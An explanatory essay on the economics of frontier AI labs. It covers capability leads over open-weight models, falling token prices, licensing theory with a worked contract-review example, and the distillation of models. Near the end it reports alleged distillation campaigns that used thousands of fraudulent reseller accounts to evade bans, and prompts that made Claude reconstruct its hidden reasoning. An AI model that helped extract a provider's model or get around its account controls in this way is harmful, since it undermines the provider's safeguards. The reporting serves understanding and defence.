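# Why AI labs hold back their strongest models and move into other industries

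## How AI labs sell models, and what a capability lead is

A frontier lab is a company that trains AI models at or near the best level anyone has reached. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best-known examples. Frontier labs charge people and businesses to use their models, and for most of the industry's history they have offered their best ones to anyone who would pay, though they don't have to. A lab whose model is ahead of its rivals' can instead keep it for its own work, or use it to run businesses in other industries, such as law or drug discovery. When labs do hold a model back, they usually give safety reasons, but holding it back to protect the public can also preserve the lab's lead, so it is hard to separate the commercial motive from the safety one.

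### What a lab sells and what it costs

The simplest product is access through an API (application programming interface), which lets a customer's software send text to the model over the internet and get text back. The lab charges for this text per million tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A firm that makes a contract-checking tool can run it on a lab's model this way without holding a copy of the model. Individuals and office workers more often pay a monthly subscription for a chat assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude. Labs also sell products built for one kind of work, such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, which write software.

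A lab pays for two kinds of computing, training and inference. Training is the long computation that sets a model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it responds. The lab pays for training before the first sale, and the cost doesn't depend on how many people use the model. Inference is running the trained model to produce answers, and the lab pays for the computing each answer uses.

Delaney and Acharya (2025), in *The Hidden AI Frontier*, put the cost of a frontier training run at close to $1 billion, a figure now more than a year old. According to *Our latest work*, by the research group Epoch AI, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, against $433 million in all of 2023. Those totals cover the whole company, so we can infer little from them about the cost of any one model. But they do show how much a lab has to earn, and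 how much depends on how long its models stay ahead.

### Measuring a lead in days

A capability lead is the time rivals would need to match what a lab's best model can do now. Time is a more useful unit than test points because a ten-point gap may be trivial on one test and huge on another.

Some of those rivals keep their models closed, while others publish open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. A lab's lead over open-weight models gets the most attention, because a customer who can run an equally good model on rented computers has little reason to pay the lab much more than the cost of renting them.

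Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured this gap with an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis that keeps scores comparable over the years. For each open-weight model, he calculated the lag as the number of days from when a publicly available proprietary model first scored at least as well to when the open-weight model's weights became public. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese lab Moonshot, scores 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 64 days before Moonshot published Kimi's weights on November 4, 2026. No better open-weight model had come out by December 3, so the gap had grown to 93 days. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. Older models had similar lags at release, with 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B and 130 for DeepSeek-R1.

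This method measures how long ago the leader was at the open-weight model's current level. But a lab deciding what to do with a new model needs to know how long it will take somebody else to reach that model's level, which nobody can measure in advance. On December 3 the leader was Claude Fable 5.2, with a score of 368. Three months is a reasonable guess for how long open-weight developers will need to match it, but only if they keep up their past pace.

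The gap looks about twice as long for hacking ability. Barry's October 2026 analysis for Epoch AI, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found that the best open-weight model on Epoch's cybersecurity index matched the scores closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. That model was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Zhipu AI.

The estimates probably range from three months to six or seven mostly because they test different abilities. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months on its general index in the first part of 2026, but its *Open-weight models* lists a gap of about seven months on a test of reasoning about photos of IKEA furniture assembly. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), independently supports the hacking figure. It estimated a lag of four to seven months in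 July 2026, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

Timing may explain some of the rest. Epoch AI published its cybersecurity estimate on October 16, almost three weeks before anyone could download Kimi K3.1 Pro, the model on which Raschka based his figure.

The measured gap also depends on whether the test questions are public. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found a gap of four to six months where the questions were public, but eight to ten months where they were private. This is probably because developers can tune a model to questions they have seen, or train on them by accident. If so, public scores make the followers look better than they are, and a leader's real margin is wider than most published figures suggest. Comparisons across several years are also difficult because models become too capable for older tests to measure well. SemiAnalysis,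 a research firm that covers chips and AI, dealt with this by splitting its history of open models into eras and using the benchmarks that mattered in each.

### What a few months are worth

A lag in months can mean a small or large difference in ability, depending on how fast ability is growing. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) offers a way to convert the lag into a difference in ability, using data from METR, an organization that measures the length of tasks a model can complete. METR defines a task's length as the time a skilled person would take to do it, and looks for the length at which the model succeeds half the time. For Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, that was about 12 hours.

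Mozilla found that open-weight models reach a given task length about 4.4 months after closed ones, and that the task length of closed models doubles every 5.5 months. The ratio between leader and follower is then

$$2^{\,4.4/5.5} \approx 1.74,$$

so at any moment the closed models can handle tasks about 1.7 times as long. Suppose instead that the doubling time fell to two months while the lag stayed the same. The ratio would be $2^{2.2}$, or about 4.6. A lead that looks short on the calendar can therefore be large in practice if progress speeds up. Mozilla's data also contain a trend in the other direction: open-weight models had the faster doubling time, 3.9 months, which would close the gap if it lasted. Mozilla campaigns for open software and has an interest in that conclusion, though its estimate of the lag is close to Epoch AI's.

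Leads over other closed labs are shorter and less stable. In late October 2026, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared the top place on Epoch's general index, with Google's Gemini 4 Argon close behind at 166. Less than three weeks later, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in the same publication that Claude Fable 5.2 had set a new record of 174. That one release put Anthropic eight points ahead of Gemini 4 Argon, about the average gap between closed and open-weight models that Epoch AI had measured earlier in the year.

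All these figures compare models that outsiders can test. Raschka notes that labs may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, and in some cases they surely have, since every model spends time inside the lab before release. Delaney and Acharya put that period at months for the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. A lab's true lead over what the public can download is the published gap plus the time the lab had the ability in-house, minus any unreleased progress by open-weight developers. Between two closed labs, unreleased progress could favor either one.

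### How fast the price of a capability falls

The price of what the leader sells is falling while rivals catch up. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) tracked the lowest cost of reaching fixed scores on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. That cost fell by about 47% a quarter, or a factor of 13 a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3-mini could score 75% on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science, for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question.

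*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) gave a lower estimate earlier, finding that prices fell five- to tenfold a year on tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and software engineering. The rate clearly depends on the test. In Roodman and Bye's data, it ranges from 7–10 times a year for games to 16–19 times for mathematics.

For a lab with a lead, the early rate of decline matters more than the average. Costs fall fastest just after a model first reaches a given level, by 66% a quarter, compared with 32% a quarter two years later. One possible explanation, which Roodman and Bye suggest but did not test, is that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new ability before competition and better technology drive the price down. If it is right, a lab whose rivals are three months behind can expect the going price of its newest ability to fall by about two thirds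 before they catch up. This estimate is rough because the lag and the price come from different tests.

Readers of the article raised two objections. The first was that AI companies sell at a loss with investors' money, so part of the fall in price is subsidy. The second was that a benchmark answer is only part of a finished job, which also needs retries, checks and a person to sign it off, and that the price of finished work probably falls much more slowly. The second objection seems more important here, because a lab that sells answers by the token faces prices that fall quickly, while one that sells completed legal or scientific work may face prices that fall more slowly.

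### Three uses of a lead

While a lead lasts, a lab can sell access to the model, keep it for internal use, or build businesses on it.

Selling access to a model brings in money from many industries at once, and the lab doesn't have to understand any of them because its customers find the uses. Some of those customers may also compete with the lab, and they get the same tool it has.

A lab that keeps a model to itself deploys it internally, which *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) defines as making a system available only to the organization that developed it. The obvious uses for such a model are writing the lab's software and helping with its research. Delaney and Acharya wrote in August 2025 that Google already had an internal-only coding assistant trained on its proprietary data.

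Building businesses means the lab sells what the model helps to produce, such as a drug candidate or consulting work. Economists call it vertical integration when one firm both makes an input and sells the goods made with it. A single industry served this way is a vertical market. Besides a good model, the lab then needs data, licences, laboratories and client relationships. Economists call these complementary assets, and other companies usually own them.

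Labs often combine these uses. In August 2025 OpenAI put GPT-5 on sale while holding back, for what it expected to be months, another model that had performed at gold-medal level on the problems of the International Mathematical Olympiad. A lab can also give only some customers access to a model, which is called restricted release. In spring 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can build sophisticated cyberattacks by itself, only to chosen defenders of important software. According to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), published by Anthropic, these defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities before attackers had a comparable model. GLM-5.3 ended that head start within about five months.

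A lab can therefore withhold a capability by never selling it, selling it to only a few customers, or selling it late. Anthropic said it restricted Mythos Preview for safety, and the use it describes fits that reason. The restriction also kept a valuable model from most competitors, but it is unclear from the decision alone how much this influenced Anthropic.

### Where the idea of commercial withholding came from

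The prediction that labs would hold models back for profit, and not just for safety, goes back at least to April 2025, when Stix and colleagues, most of them at the safety organization Apollo Research, argued that the most valuable thing a lab could do with a very capable model was to automate the work of its own AI researchers, who are scarce and expensive. The leading lab would then pull further ahead and might "taper down" what it offered outsiders. Some systems might only ever be used inside the company. Stix and colleagues based their argument on incentives, and acknowledged that the public knew very little about how labs used their models internally.

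Delaney and Acharya made much the same case that August. Why sell competitors a tool that would speed up their research?

Online forum users responding to forecasts of very fast AI progress offered a version of the argument that had little to do with research. They suggested that once a model could run a business with modest human help, a lab might earn more by hiring bright people to start companies in-house, and owning those companies outright, than by renting the model to outsiders. Some also expected labs to stop selling models that were too useful for hacking, because lawsuits and political pressure would cost more than the sales brought in. Others replied that making models and using them well are separate skills, and that technology executives know too little about other industries to run companies in them.

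By 2026 the idea had reached the business press. Big Technology's *When Artificial Intelligence Is Too Valuable To Sell* argued that what a lab should sell depends on the size of its lead. One or two labs far ahead of everyone else should sell their models at a high markup, while labs that are roughly tied should sell products built on their models, because competition will push down model prices. A lab with a narrow lead might do best to keep its strongest model and use it to build products that competitors cannot match. The newsletter placed OpenAI and Anthropic in this last group. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had disavowed holding models back that week, saying "I want to put that in everyone's hands." Big Technology also warned that doing so would probably wipe out most of a lab's API revenue just as it prepared to go public.

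## When private use of a model pays more than selling access

A lab that keeps its best model to itself gives up what customers would have paid for it. It comes out ahead only if keeping the model from competitors raises its own businesses' profits by more than that lost revenue. Economists studied this choice long before AI labs faced it, for firms that had patented a cheaper way to make something and could license it to a competitor. Their results apply fairly well to AI, and they depend heavily on how the buyer pays.

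### Licensing an invention to a competitor

In *On the Licensing of Innovations*, Katz and Shapiro (1985) studied two producers, one of which obtains an innovation and can license it to the other for a fixed fee. They found that the owner keeps a major innovation to itself, while equally efficient firms tend to license minor ones. A major innovation drives the competitor out of the market, and the competitor could not afford a fee large enough to replace the profit the owner would lose by licensing to it.

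Arora and Fosfuri (1999), in *Licensing the Market for Technology*, split the decision to license a technology into two effects. The revenue effect is the part of the buyer's profit that the seller collects as a fee. The rent dissipation effect is the profit the seller loses to added competition. Selling a license is profitable when the revenue effect is larger. Fosfuri (2006) used the same two effects to explain how often large firms license their technology.

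Rent dissipation matters only to a seller that also competes with the buyer. A lab with no legal business has no legal profits to lose by selling its model to law firms. Once it opens a legal business, those firms are also its competitors, and selling them the model can reduce its own profits.

### A worked example

Suppose a lab owns a firm that reviews contracts, and that one other firm does the same work. Each firm decides how many contracts to review, and the price of a review is 100 minus the total number the two firms carry out. A review costs a firm 20 if it uses the lab's model, including the computing, and 40 if it doesn't. Economists call this kind of rivalry, in which firms choose quantities, Cournot competition. When each firm picks its most profitable quantity given the other's choice, a firm with unit cost $c_1$ facing a competitor with unit cost $c_2$ produces

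$$q_1=\frac{100-2c_1+c_2}{3}$$

and earns a profit of $q_1^2$.

If the lab keeps the model, its own firm has a cost of 20 and the rival a cost of 40. The lab's firm reviews 33.3 contracts, the rival reviews 13.3, and the price settles at 53.3. The lab earns 1,111 and the rival 178.

If the lab sells the model for a flat fee, both firms have a cost of 20. Each reviews 26.7 contracts and earns 711, and the price drops to 46.7. The rival will pay at most the difference the model makes to its profit, which is 711 − 178 = 533. The lab therefore earns up to 711 + 533 = 1,244, more than it would earn by keeping the model to itself.

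The lab does better still by charging 20 for every contract the rival reviews with the model. The rival's cost is then 20 for the work plus 20 for the lab, or 40 in all, exactly what it was without the model. Both firms therefore choose the same quantities as when the lab kept the model. The lab's own firm still earns 1,111, and the lab also collects 20 on each of 13.3 contracts, for a total of 1,378. (The rival gains nothing from this deal, so in practice the lab would have to charge slightly less.)

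If the model is more important, so that a review without it costs 60, a rival without the model can't profitably review any contracts. The lab's firm then has the market to itself and earns 1,600. Selling access for a flat fee would bring the lab 711 from its own firm and 711 from the rival, for a total of 1,422. Charging the rival 40 per contract would have the same outcome as keeping the model, because the rival would review no contracts.

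| What the lab does | Rival's cost without the model is 40 | Rival's cost without the model is 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps the model | 1,111 | 1,600 |
| Sells it for a flat fee | 1,244 | 1,422 |
| Charges for each contract | 1,378 | 1,600 |

The crossing point between keeping and a flat fee lies somewhere between these two cases. Write $g$ for the gap between the rival's cost without the model and its cost of 20 with it. The lab earns $(80+g)^2/9$ by keeping the model. With a flat fee it earns the combined profit of two firms with a cost of 20, minus what the rival could have earned anyway. The fee is the better choice when

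$$\frac{2\cdot 80^2-(80-2g)^2}{9}>\frac{(80+g)^2}{9},$$

which simplifies to $160g>5g^2$, or $g<32$. Above a gap of 32, keeping the model beats selling it for a flat fee. The charge per contract beats keeping for every gap up to 40, where the rival drops out.

These are special cases of general results that Hsu and Wang give in *On the Licensing of Innovations under Strategic Delegation* for two firms facing a straight-line demand curve. The paper adds the case where owners reward managers partly for revenue, which makes both firms more aggressive and licensing less likely. In the contract example, the gap above which keeping the model private beats licensing it for a flat fee falls from 32 to about 12, and the charge per contract stops adding anything at a gap of about 27. Labs that pursue growth as well as profit may therefore withhold models a little more readily than the basic example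 suggests.

### Why a meter removes much of the reason to withhold

Charging per contract works so well because it lets the lab sell the model and still keep its cost advantage, as Wang (1998) pointed out in *Fee versus royalty licensing in a Cournot duopoly model*. The rival saves 20 on every contract and pays that 20 to the lab. These savings are the whole gain from the sale. People who need contracts reviewed don't benefit, since the price stays at 53.3.

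API pricing comes close to charging for each job. If reviewing each contract takes roughly the same amount of text, a price per token is effectively a price per contract. So a lab that sells through an API can supply a competitor and profit from every job the competitor wins. A monthly subscription with generous limits is closer to a flat fee, which gives a lab that competes with its subscribers more reason to limit what it offers them.

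Kamien and Tauman (1986), in *Fees versus royalties and the private value of a patent*, found that an inventor who stays out of the market earns more from a flat fee than from a per-unit royalty, because the royalty makes buyers produce less. A royalty becomes attractive when the inventor also competes. Most actual licences include a royalty. In a 1984 survey cited by Hsu and Wang, 39% used a royalty alone, 46% combined a royalty with a fixed fee, and only 13% used a fixed fee alone.

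### The one-monopoly-profit argument

When each review costs 20, the most anyone can earn in this market is 1,600. In the second version of the example, where the rival can't operate without the model, the lab earns that 1,600 whether it keeps the model to itself or charges the rival 40 per contract to use it. Taking over its customer's business doesn't increase the lab's profit, because there is only one monopoly profit to collect.

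Chicago School economists and lawyers, including Robert Bork and Richard Posner, argued against worrying about monopolists that expand into neighboring markets, because a monopolist gains from expanding only if it adds value there. Farrell and Weiser (2002), in *Modularity, Vertical Integration, and Open Access Policies*, illustrate the argument with a company that has a monopoly on game consoles. If game makers compete, each console owner gets games worth $100 more than they cost. If one company controls the games, that surplus falls to $70. A console maker that took over the games would therefore have to cut the console's price by $30 to keep its buyers. If it earned $20 per customer from its games monopoly, it would end up $10 worse off on each one. To gain from the takeover, it would have to add value, for instance by making better games than anyone else.

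The same logic gives a lab a reason to leave some industries to its customers. Suppose the rival reviewer is better at using the model than the lab's own firm, so that its cost with the model is 10 and the firm's is 20. The rival's cost without the model is still 60. The lab earns 1,600 if it keeps the model private, and 1,620 if it charges the rival 44 per contract for access and keeps its own firm in business. The more skill and experience customers have that the lab lacks, the more the lab can earn by selling to them.

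Farrell and Weiser accept the argument as a starting point and then list eight exceptions, several of which apply to AI labs. Labs also face a commitment problem, which *A Primer on Foreclosure* (Rey and Tirole, 2006) treats as the main motive for denying competitors an essential input. Suppose the lab owns no reviewer and offers one an exclusive licence for 1,600. Once that reviewer has paid, the lab could earn up to another 711 by licensing a second one. The first reviewer expects this and will offer much less than 1,600. If the lab owns the first reviewer, it bears the loss from a second sale itself and has no reason to make it. Owning the business can therefore earn the lab the full 1,600 when buyers would not believe its promise of exclusivity.

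### What makes withholding pay again

The metered sale in the example works only if the lab can charge this customer what the model is worth to them. But providers typically charge a fixed price per token whatever the task, according to *Learning the Cost of Reliable Inference* (2026), even though the value of the answer differs enormously between tasks.

Suppose the model saves a contract reviewer 20 per job but saves most of the lab's other customers only 5. If the lab sets a single price of 5 to suit the majority, the rival reviewer pays much less than the model is worth to it. The lab's income from contract review falls to 919, compared with the 1,111 it would earn by keeping the model to itself. Selling becomes more profitable only above a price of about 10.3, roughly half of what the model is worth to the competitor. Farrell and Weiser describe a similar problem among cable companies,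 which had reason to block streaming video on their internet connections because it would undercut their high markups on premium channels.

Financial trading is a more extreme case, often cited by people who expect labs to keep their models private. Say a price difference between two exchanges is worth $1 million a year to the only trader who knows about it. When a second trader finds it, the two bid against each other and the difference shrinks, perhaps by half, so they share $500,000. Finding the opportunity might take only a few thousand tokens, and the profit doesn't depend on how many the trader used, so a lab that sold such a model by the token would give away nearly all of its value.

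A lab in this position can change what it charges for before it resorts to withholding the model. Peterson (2026), in *Is the business of frontier AI companies selling tokens?*, describes how a lab whose model helps find a drug might take payments at agreed milestones, a royalty on sales, or a share in the company. A royalty on drug sales applies the example's charge per contract to an industry in which token use is a poor measure of value. OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, has proposed both licensing and payment by outcome. OpenAI also holds a stake in Thrive Holdings, so its return depends on the company's earnings as well as its token use.

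Customers can also start to compete with the model. Farrell and Weiser give the example of Netscape, whose web browser at first made Microsoft's Windows more useful but threatened to eventually make the choice of operating system unimportant. Companies whose coding tools run on a lab's model can see which of its suggestions programmers accept and use that data to train their own models.

Other assumptions fail for reasons specific to AI. A buyer may use the model's answers to copy its abilities. Computing power is limited, so serving a customer can leave less for the lab's own work. Some customers are rival labs, which could use the model to speed up their research. Some researchers interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) gave this risk as a reason to keep a model private. A lab can also take a middle course and serve competitors on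 worse terms than its own products get, as in the formal model in *The Inference Bottleneck* (2026).

### Several labs with similar models

Now suppose a second lab has an equally good model, and each lab owns a contract-review firm. Reviewing contracts requires a model, and many newcomers would enter the business if they could get one. If neither lab sells access, the market has two firms, which earn 711 each.

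If neither lab sells access to its model, each earns 711. If one lab sells a newcomer access for a flat fee, the three firms each earn 400 before the fee. The fee can be as high as 400, which would bring the selling lab's total to 800, while the other lab earns only 400. If the second lab also sells access to a newcomer, the four firms each earn 256 before fees, and each lab gets 512 if it charges the highest fee it can. At these fees, each lab earns more by selling whatever the other does, but both earn less than if neither had sold.

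This example illustrates Arora and Fosfuri's main result. In their analysis, which leaves out per-unit charges, an owner that has the product market to itself never licenses, because it bears the whole cost of the extra competition. In the example, its profit would fall from 1,600 to 1,422. When there are two owners, the other one bears part of that cost. They conclude that technology owners have a reason to collude and restrict licensing, since all of them would earn more if none of them licensed.

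The result weakens as the products become more different, because a newcomer using one lab's model then competes mainly with that lab's own firm. Arora and Fosfuri report that licensing is common for chemicals that vary little between producers, such as petrochemicals, and limited in pharmaceuticals. They also find that technology owners who don't make the product themselves license more, and that their presence can push other owners to license too. In AI, developers of open-weight models play a similar role, since anyone can use their models to enter the market.

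### How far the size of the lead settles the matter

Under Big Technology's rule from July 2026, labs should sell models when they are far ahead, sell products when they are tied, and keep their best models when they are slightly ahead. We can check this rule against the example, where the size of the lead corresponds to the cost gap because a competitor that can't buy the leader's model will use the next best one.

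The advice for a long lead is right only if the lab charges by use rather than a flat fee. With a gap of 40 or more, charging per contract earns as much as keeping the model private, and it earns more wherever customers are better at the work. The advice for a tie is also right. When the gap is zero, the lab can't charge more than cost for the model, and all its profit comes from the contract-review business.

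The advice for a narrow lead is harder to defend. With a gap of 5, keeping the model private earns 803, selling access for a flat fee earns 878, and charging per contract earns 919. Keeping it private earns the least because withholding a slightly better model does little harm to the rival, which buys the second-best model from someone else.

Big Technology argued that a lab with a narrow lead will soon have to compete on products anyway. That argument concerns what happens after the lead is gone. Suppose the lead lasts one quarter and both firms earn 711 a quarter afterwards. Withholding costs the lab 919 − 803, or about 116. If the head start wins it clients who stay, the lab can recover that amount, ignoring interest, with 2% more profit per quarter for a little over two years, which seems a modest gain to expect.

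But this calculation covers one industry, and the lab sells to hundreds. In nearly all of them, the lab has no business of its own that would benefit from keeping the model private, so it would lose revenue and gain nothing. A narrow lead probably justifies withholding a model only if the lab's own products already cover much of what the model is good for, or if the lab can refuse the model to competitors in a particular industry while selling it to everyone else.

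### Competition and the price of tokens

Labs have a stronger reason to move into products if competition will eliminate the profit on tokens anyway. *Up the Stack*, by the Princeton researchers Narayanan and Kapur, makes this case in detail. It starts from the Bertrand paradox, in which even two firms that sell identical goods and compete on price will undercut each other until the price equals the cost of producing one more unit.

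Real markets usually escape the paradox, but Narayanan and Kapur think AI inference has few ways to escape it. At least three labs make models that perform alike, and hundreds of benchmarks make this obvious to buyers. The labs have similar costs, and each can serve the whole world. Software that routes requests between providers makes switching easy, and the makers of cheaper models would undercut any attempt to keep prices up. High volume wouldn't solve the problem either. If investors put $4–8 trillion into AI infrastructure and want it back within five years, a net margin of 5% would require $16–32 trillion of revenue a year.

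They also looked at six industries that needed huge infrastructure investments and found that the builders rarely kept much of the value they created. Airlines typically have net margins of 2–4%. In the late 1990s telecom companies expanded capacity 186,000-fold in seven years, and prices collapsed. Cloud computing and chip manufacturing were partial exceptions. Cloud companies made it expensive for customers to leave, and the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC came close to a monopoly on the most advanced chips. A colleague of theirs, Mihir Kshirsagar, instead attributes the low profits of railroads, electricity and telecom to regulation.

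Narayanan and Kapur expect the labs to move "up the stack", from models to products, then to software that runs parts of a customer's business, and perhaps to AI workers that a company pays for much as it pays staff. An assistant that holds years of a company's documents and habits is hard to replace, even if the model inside it is easy to replace. Charging for results would let the labs collect more of the value, but someone has to measure the results. If a lab charges per resolved support ticket, customers will pack several problems into one ticket, and the lab will be tempted to close tickets without fixing anything. Labs could also end up withholding their models through neglect. The essay reports a prediction by the AI researcher Nathan Lambert that they will let their API businesses decay to protect more profitable products.

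Price data only partly support the argument. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) found that token prices fell about 600-fold overall from 2020 to 2026. Prices halved every 1.1 years for cheap models and every 1.55 years for mid-range ones. Flagship prices showed no clear decline, because the newest flagships reason at length before answering and cost on average 31.5 times as much as models that don't. This is compatible with Roodman and Bye's finding that any fixed level of ability gets cheaper very quickly. Labs keep their top prices up by replacing their top model, which requires staying ahead of competitors.

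Open-weight models don't necessarily lower prices. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) found that Moonshot's Kimi K3 reached frontier-level ability at a frontier-level price, and was not clearly cheaper after accounting for speed and token use. The paper compares free models to open-source software, which shifted profits within the industry, mostly to companies that controlled distribution or the customer relationship.

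There are also theoretical reasons for prices to stay above cost. In an example from *Learning the Cost of Reliable Inference*, one provider can generate a token for $0.01 and another for $0.04. Competition drives the price down to $0.04, the second provider's cost, and the first still makes $0.03 on each token. A lab with lower costs than its rivals on a particular task therefore keeps a margin there. *Upstream Competition between Vertically Integrated Firms* (Bourreau, Hombert and colleagues, 2010) shows that even an identical input can sell above cost when its suppliers also compete in the final market. A supplier that earns fees on its customers' sales has less reason to undercut them, so the other suppliers may prefer to leave it that business and benefit from the milder competition.

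The labs' valuations give them a strong reason to look for income beyond selling tokens. Investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion in March 2026 and Anthropic at $965 billion in May. Peterson calculates that to justify those figures at a 15% discount rate, with a quarter of revenue eventually left over as cash, the two companies would need combined revenue of $2.79 trillion a year within ten years. With a 10% discount rate and a 40% cash margin, they would need $733 billion. Selling access could conceivably bring in that much, but a 40% margin is unlikely if prices are falling towards cost. Peterson adds that the valuations don't reveal what investors expect.

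### Who would profit from AGI

Contributors to online forums have extended the same argument to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do practically any intellectual work a person can, and asked who would profit from it. One argued that profits will go to whoever owns what is still scarce, such as chips, land or private data, rather than to the companies building AGI. In this view, once AI does most AI research, every lab with similar chips and data should arrive at much the same software, whatever design it started from. The labs will then be selling the same thing, and competition will take away their margins. In finance, hedge funds compete fiercely with one another while Bloomberg, which sells them all data, does very well.

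The argument allows for a lab that reaches AGI a few months before the others and makes a fortune in the meantime. It also assumes that software will converge before the leader can turn its head start into a lasting advantage. Nobody knows how long convergence would take.

One reply was that the labs needn't sell AGI, because they could use it themselves before anyone else could. Another writer, who also favored in-house companies, suggested starting with trading and perhaps drug discovery, where exclusive access to the best model matters most. Private use avoids the problem of low token prices only while the lab keeps its lead or if it acquires something its rivals lack. If ten labs with the same model all open contract-review firms, each earns 53 in the example, compared with 1,600 for a single firm.

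Skeptics compared labs to shopping center owners, who rent space to coffee shops instead of selling the coffee themselves. The reply was that coffee shops aren't very profitable and landlords aren't especially good at running them, whereas a few industries have margins high enough to justify keeping a model private. On that view, labs would keep selling their second-best models to the public and reserve the best for a handful of uses. This seems more plausible than a general retreat from selling, and it fits the example, in which withholding a model pays in markets where charging by usage doesn't properly reflect its value.

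Others pointed out that "the labs" don't make decisions as a group. Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta all have plenty of computing power, and if even one of them keeps selling, the others' customers can switch to it. The two-lab calculation supports this point, since selling is the better choice for each lab even when both would gain from holding back. But if the lab that keeps selling is three months behind, the leader can still gain by withholding its model. That gain is at most the value of a three-month lead, which may be a great deal if progress is fast.

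## How copying, scarce computing power and automated research favour holding back

The contract-review example assumed that selling a model has no effect on the lab's lead. In practice, selling can shorten the lead because it helps rivals copy the model and do research, and because it takes up chips.

### How one model learns from another

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The name comes from a 2015 paper by Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, in which the student learned to match the probabilities the teacher gave to possible answers. A rival lab rarely has those probabilities, so it uses the teacher's text instead. According to Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, the rival sends questions to a stronger model, usually through its API, and trains its own model to predict the answers.

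A teacher can also help with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to high scores. The teacher writes the problems or grades the attempts.

The reasoning that a teacher model writes before its final answer is often the most useful thing for a student model to copy. *The Distillation Game* (2026) measured the value of this reasoning by training Llama-3.2-3B, a small open-weight model from Meta, on outputs from three commercial models. It then tested the student on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and MATH, a set of competition problems.

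| What the student trained on | GSM8K, % correct | MATH, % correct |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Questions and answers only | 3.4 | 11.3 |
| Reasoning from Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 51.8 | 12.1 |
| Reasoning from Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53.6 | 16.3 |
| Reasoning from GPT-5.4 mini | 54.8 | 14.8 |

On the grade-school problems, nearly all of the student model's improvement came from the reasoning. On the competition problems, adding the reasoning raised its score only 1 to 5 points above training on the answers alone. The student learned less from summaries of the reasoning than from the full text, but still a useful amount. So a lab that hides the reasoning and shows customers a summary makes copying harder but doesn't prevent it. A rival lab would probably gain much less than this student did, because the student was tiny and the rival starts with a far better model.

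### The allegations of February 2026

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese labs of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek.

Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China. It alleged that the labs bought access from resellers, who spread requests across many accounts on Anthropic's API and on cloud platforms. One reseller ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the copying with unrelated customers' requests. When Anthropic banned an account, a new one replaced it.

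Hiding the reasoning only partly protected against copying. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step, which produces text similar to the hidden reasoning. DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers against a scoring guide, for use in reinforcement learning. Moonshot later tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning too.

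Anthropic caught MiniMax's copying campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. If that is typical, a lab that releases its best model can expect copying to start almost at once.

Anthropic traced the campaigns through internet addresses, request data and, in some cases, information from other companies. The totals are Anthropic's own figures, and the number of exchanges is a poor guide to how much each lab learned. MiniMax accounted for nearly four fifths of the exchanges, but Moonshot, with about a fifth, went on to make the best open-weight model.

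People also disagree about what to call the practice. Fortune (2026) asked where theft ends and standard practice begins, since labs routinely distill their own large models into cheaper ones. A memo from Fudan University (2026) in Shanghai objected less to the facts than to Anthropic's framing of the matter as one of national security.

Anthropic gave security reasons for opposing copying. It argued that copied models are unlikely to keep their safeguards against bioweapons and cyberattacks, and that copying undermines US controls on chip exports. To counter copying, it built tools to spot suspicious traffic, checked some kinds of account more strictly, shared evidence with other labs and began work on making Claude's outputs less useful for training other models. A lab that cared only about revenue would have done much the same, so these steps are weak evidence of Anthropic's motive.

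### How much of catching up is copying

Withholding a model slows rivals only to the extent that they would have learned from it. Anthropic wrote that the Chinese labs' advances depend "in significant part" on capabilities extracted from American models, but didn't estimate the share. Beren (2026) strongly disagreed in *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be*, arguing that a frontier model's outputs are a cheap way to start teaching a new model to reason, but are far from the main driver of Chinese progress, and that losing them wouldn't slow it much.

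One experiment supports him. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared the two methods on open-weight Qwen2.5 models and found that reinforcement learning improved their reasoning more than distillation did, both at 0.5 to 7 billion parameters and at 32 billion. At the largest size this held for one reinforcement learning recipe but not for another, probably because the second used questions that were too easy. A follower with hard enough problems and enough computing can therefore get a long way without a teacher. (It may still want a stronger model to write the problems.)

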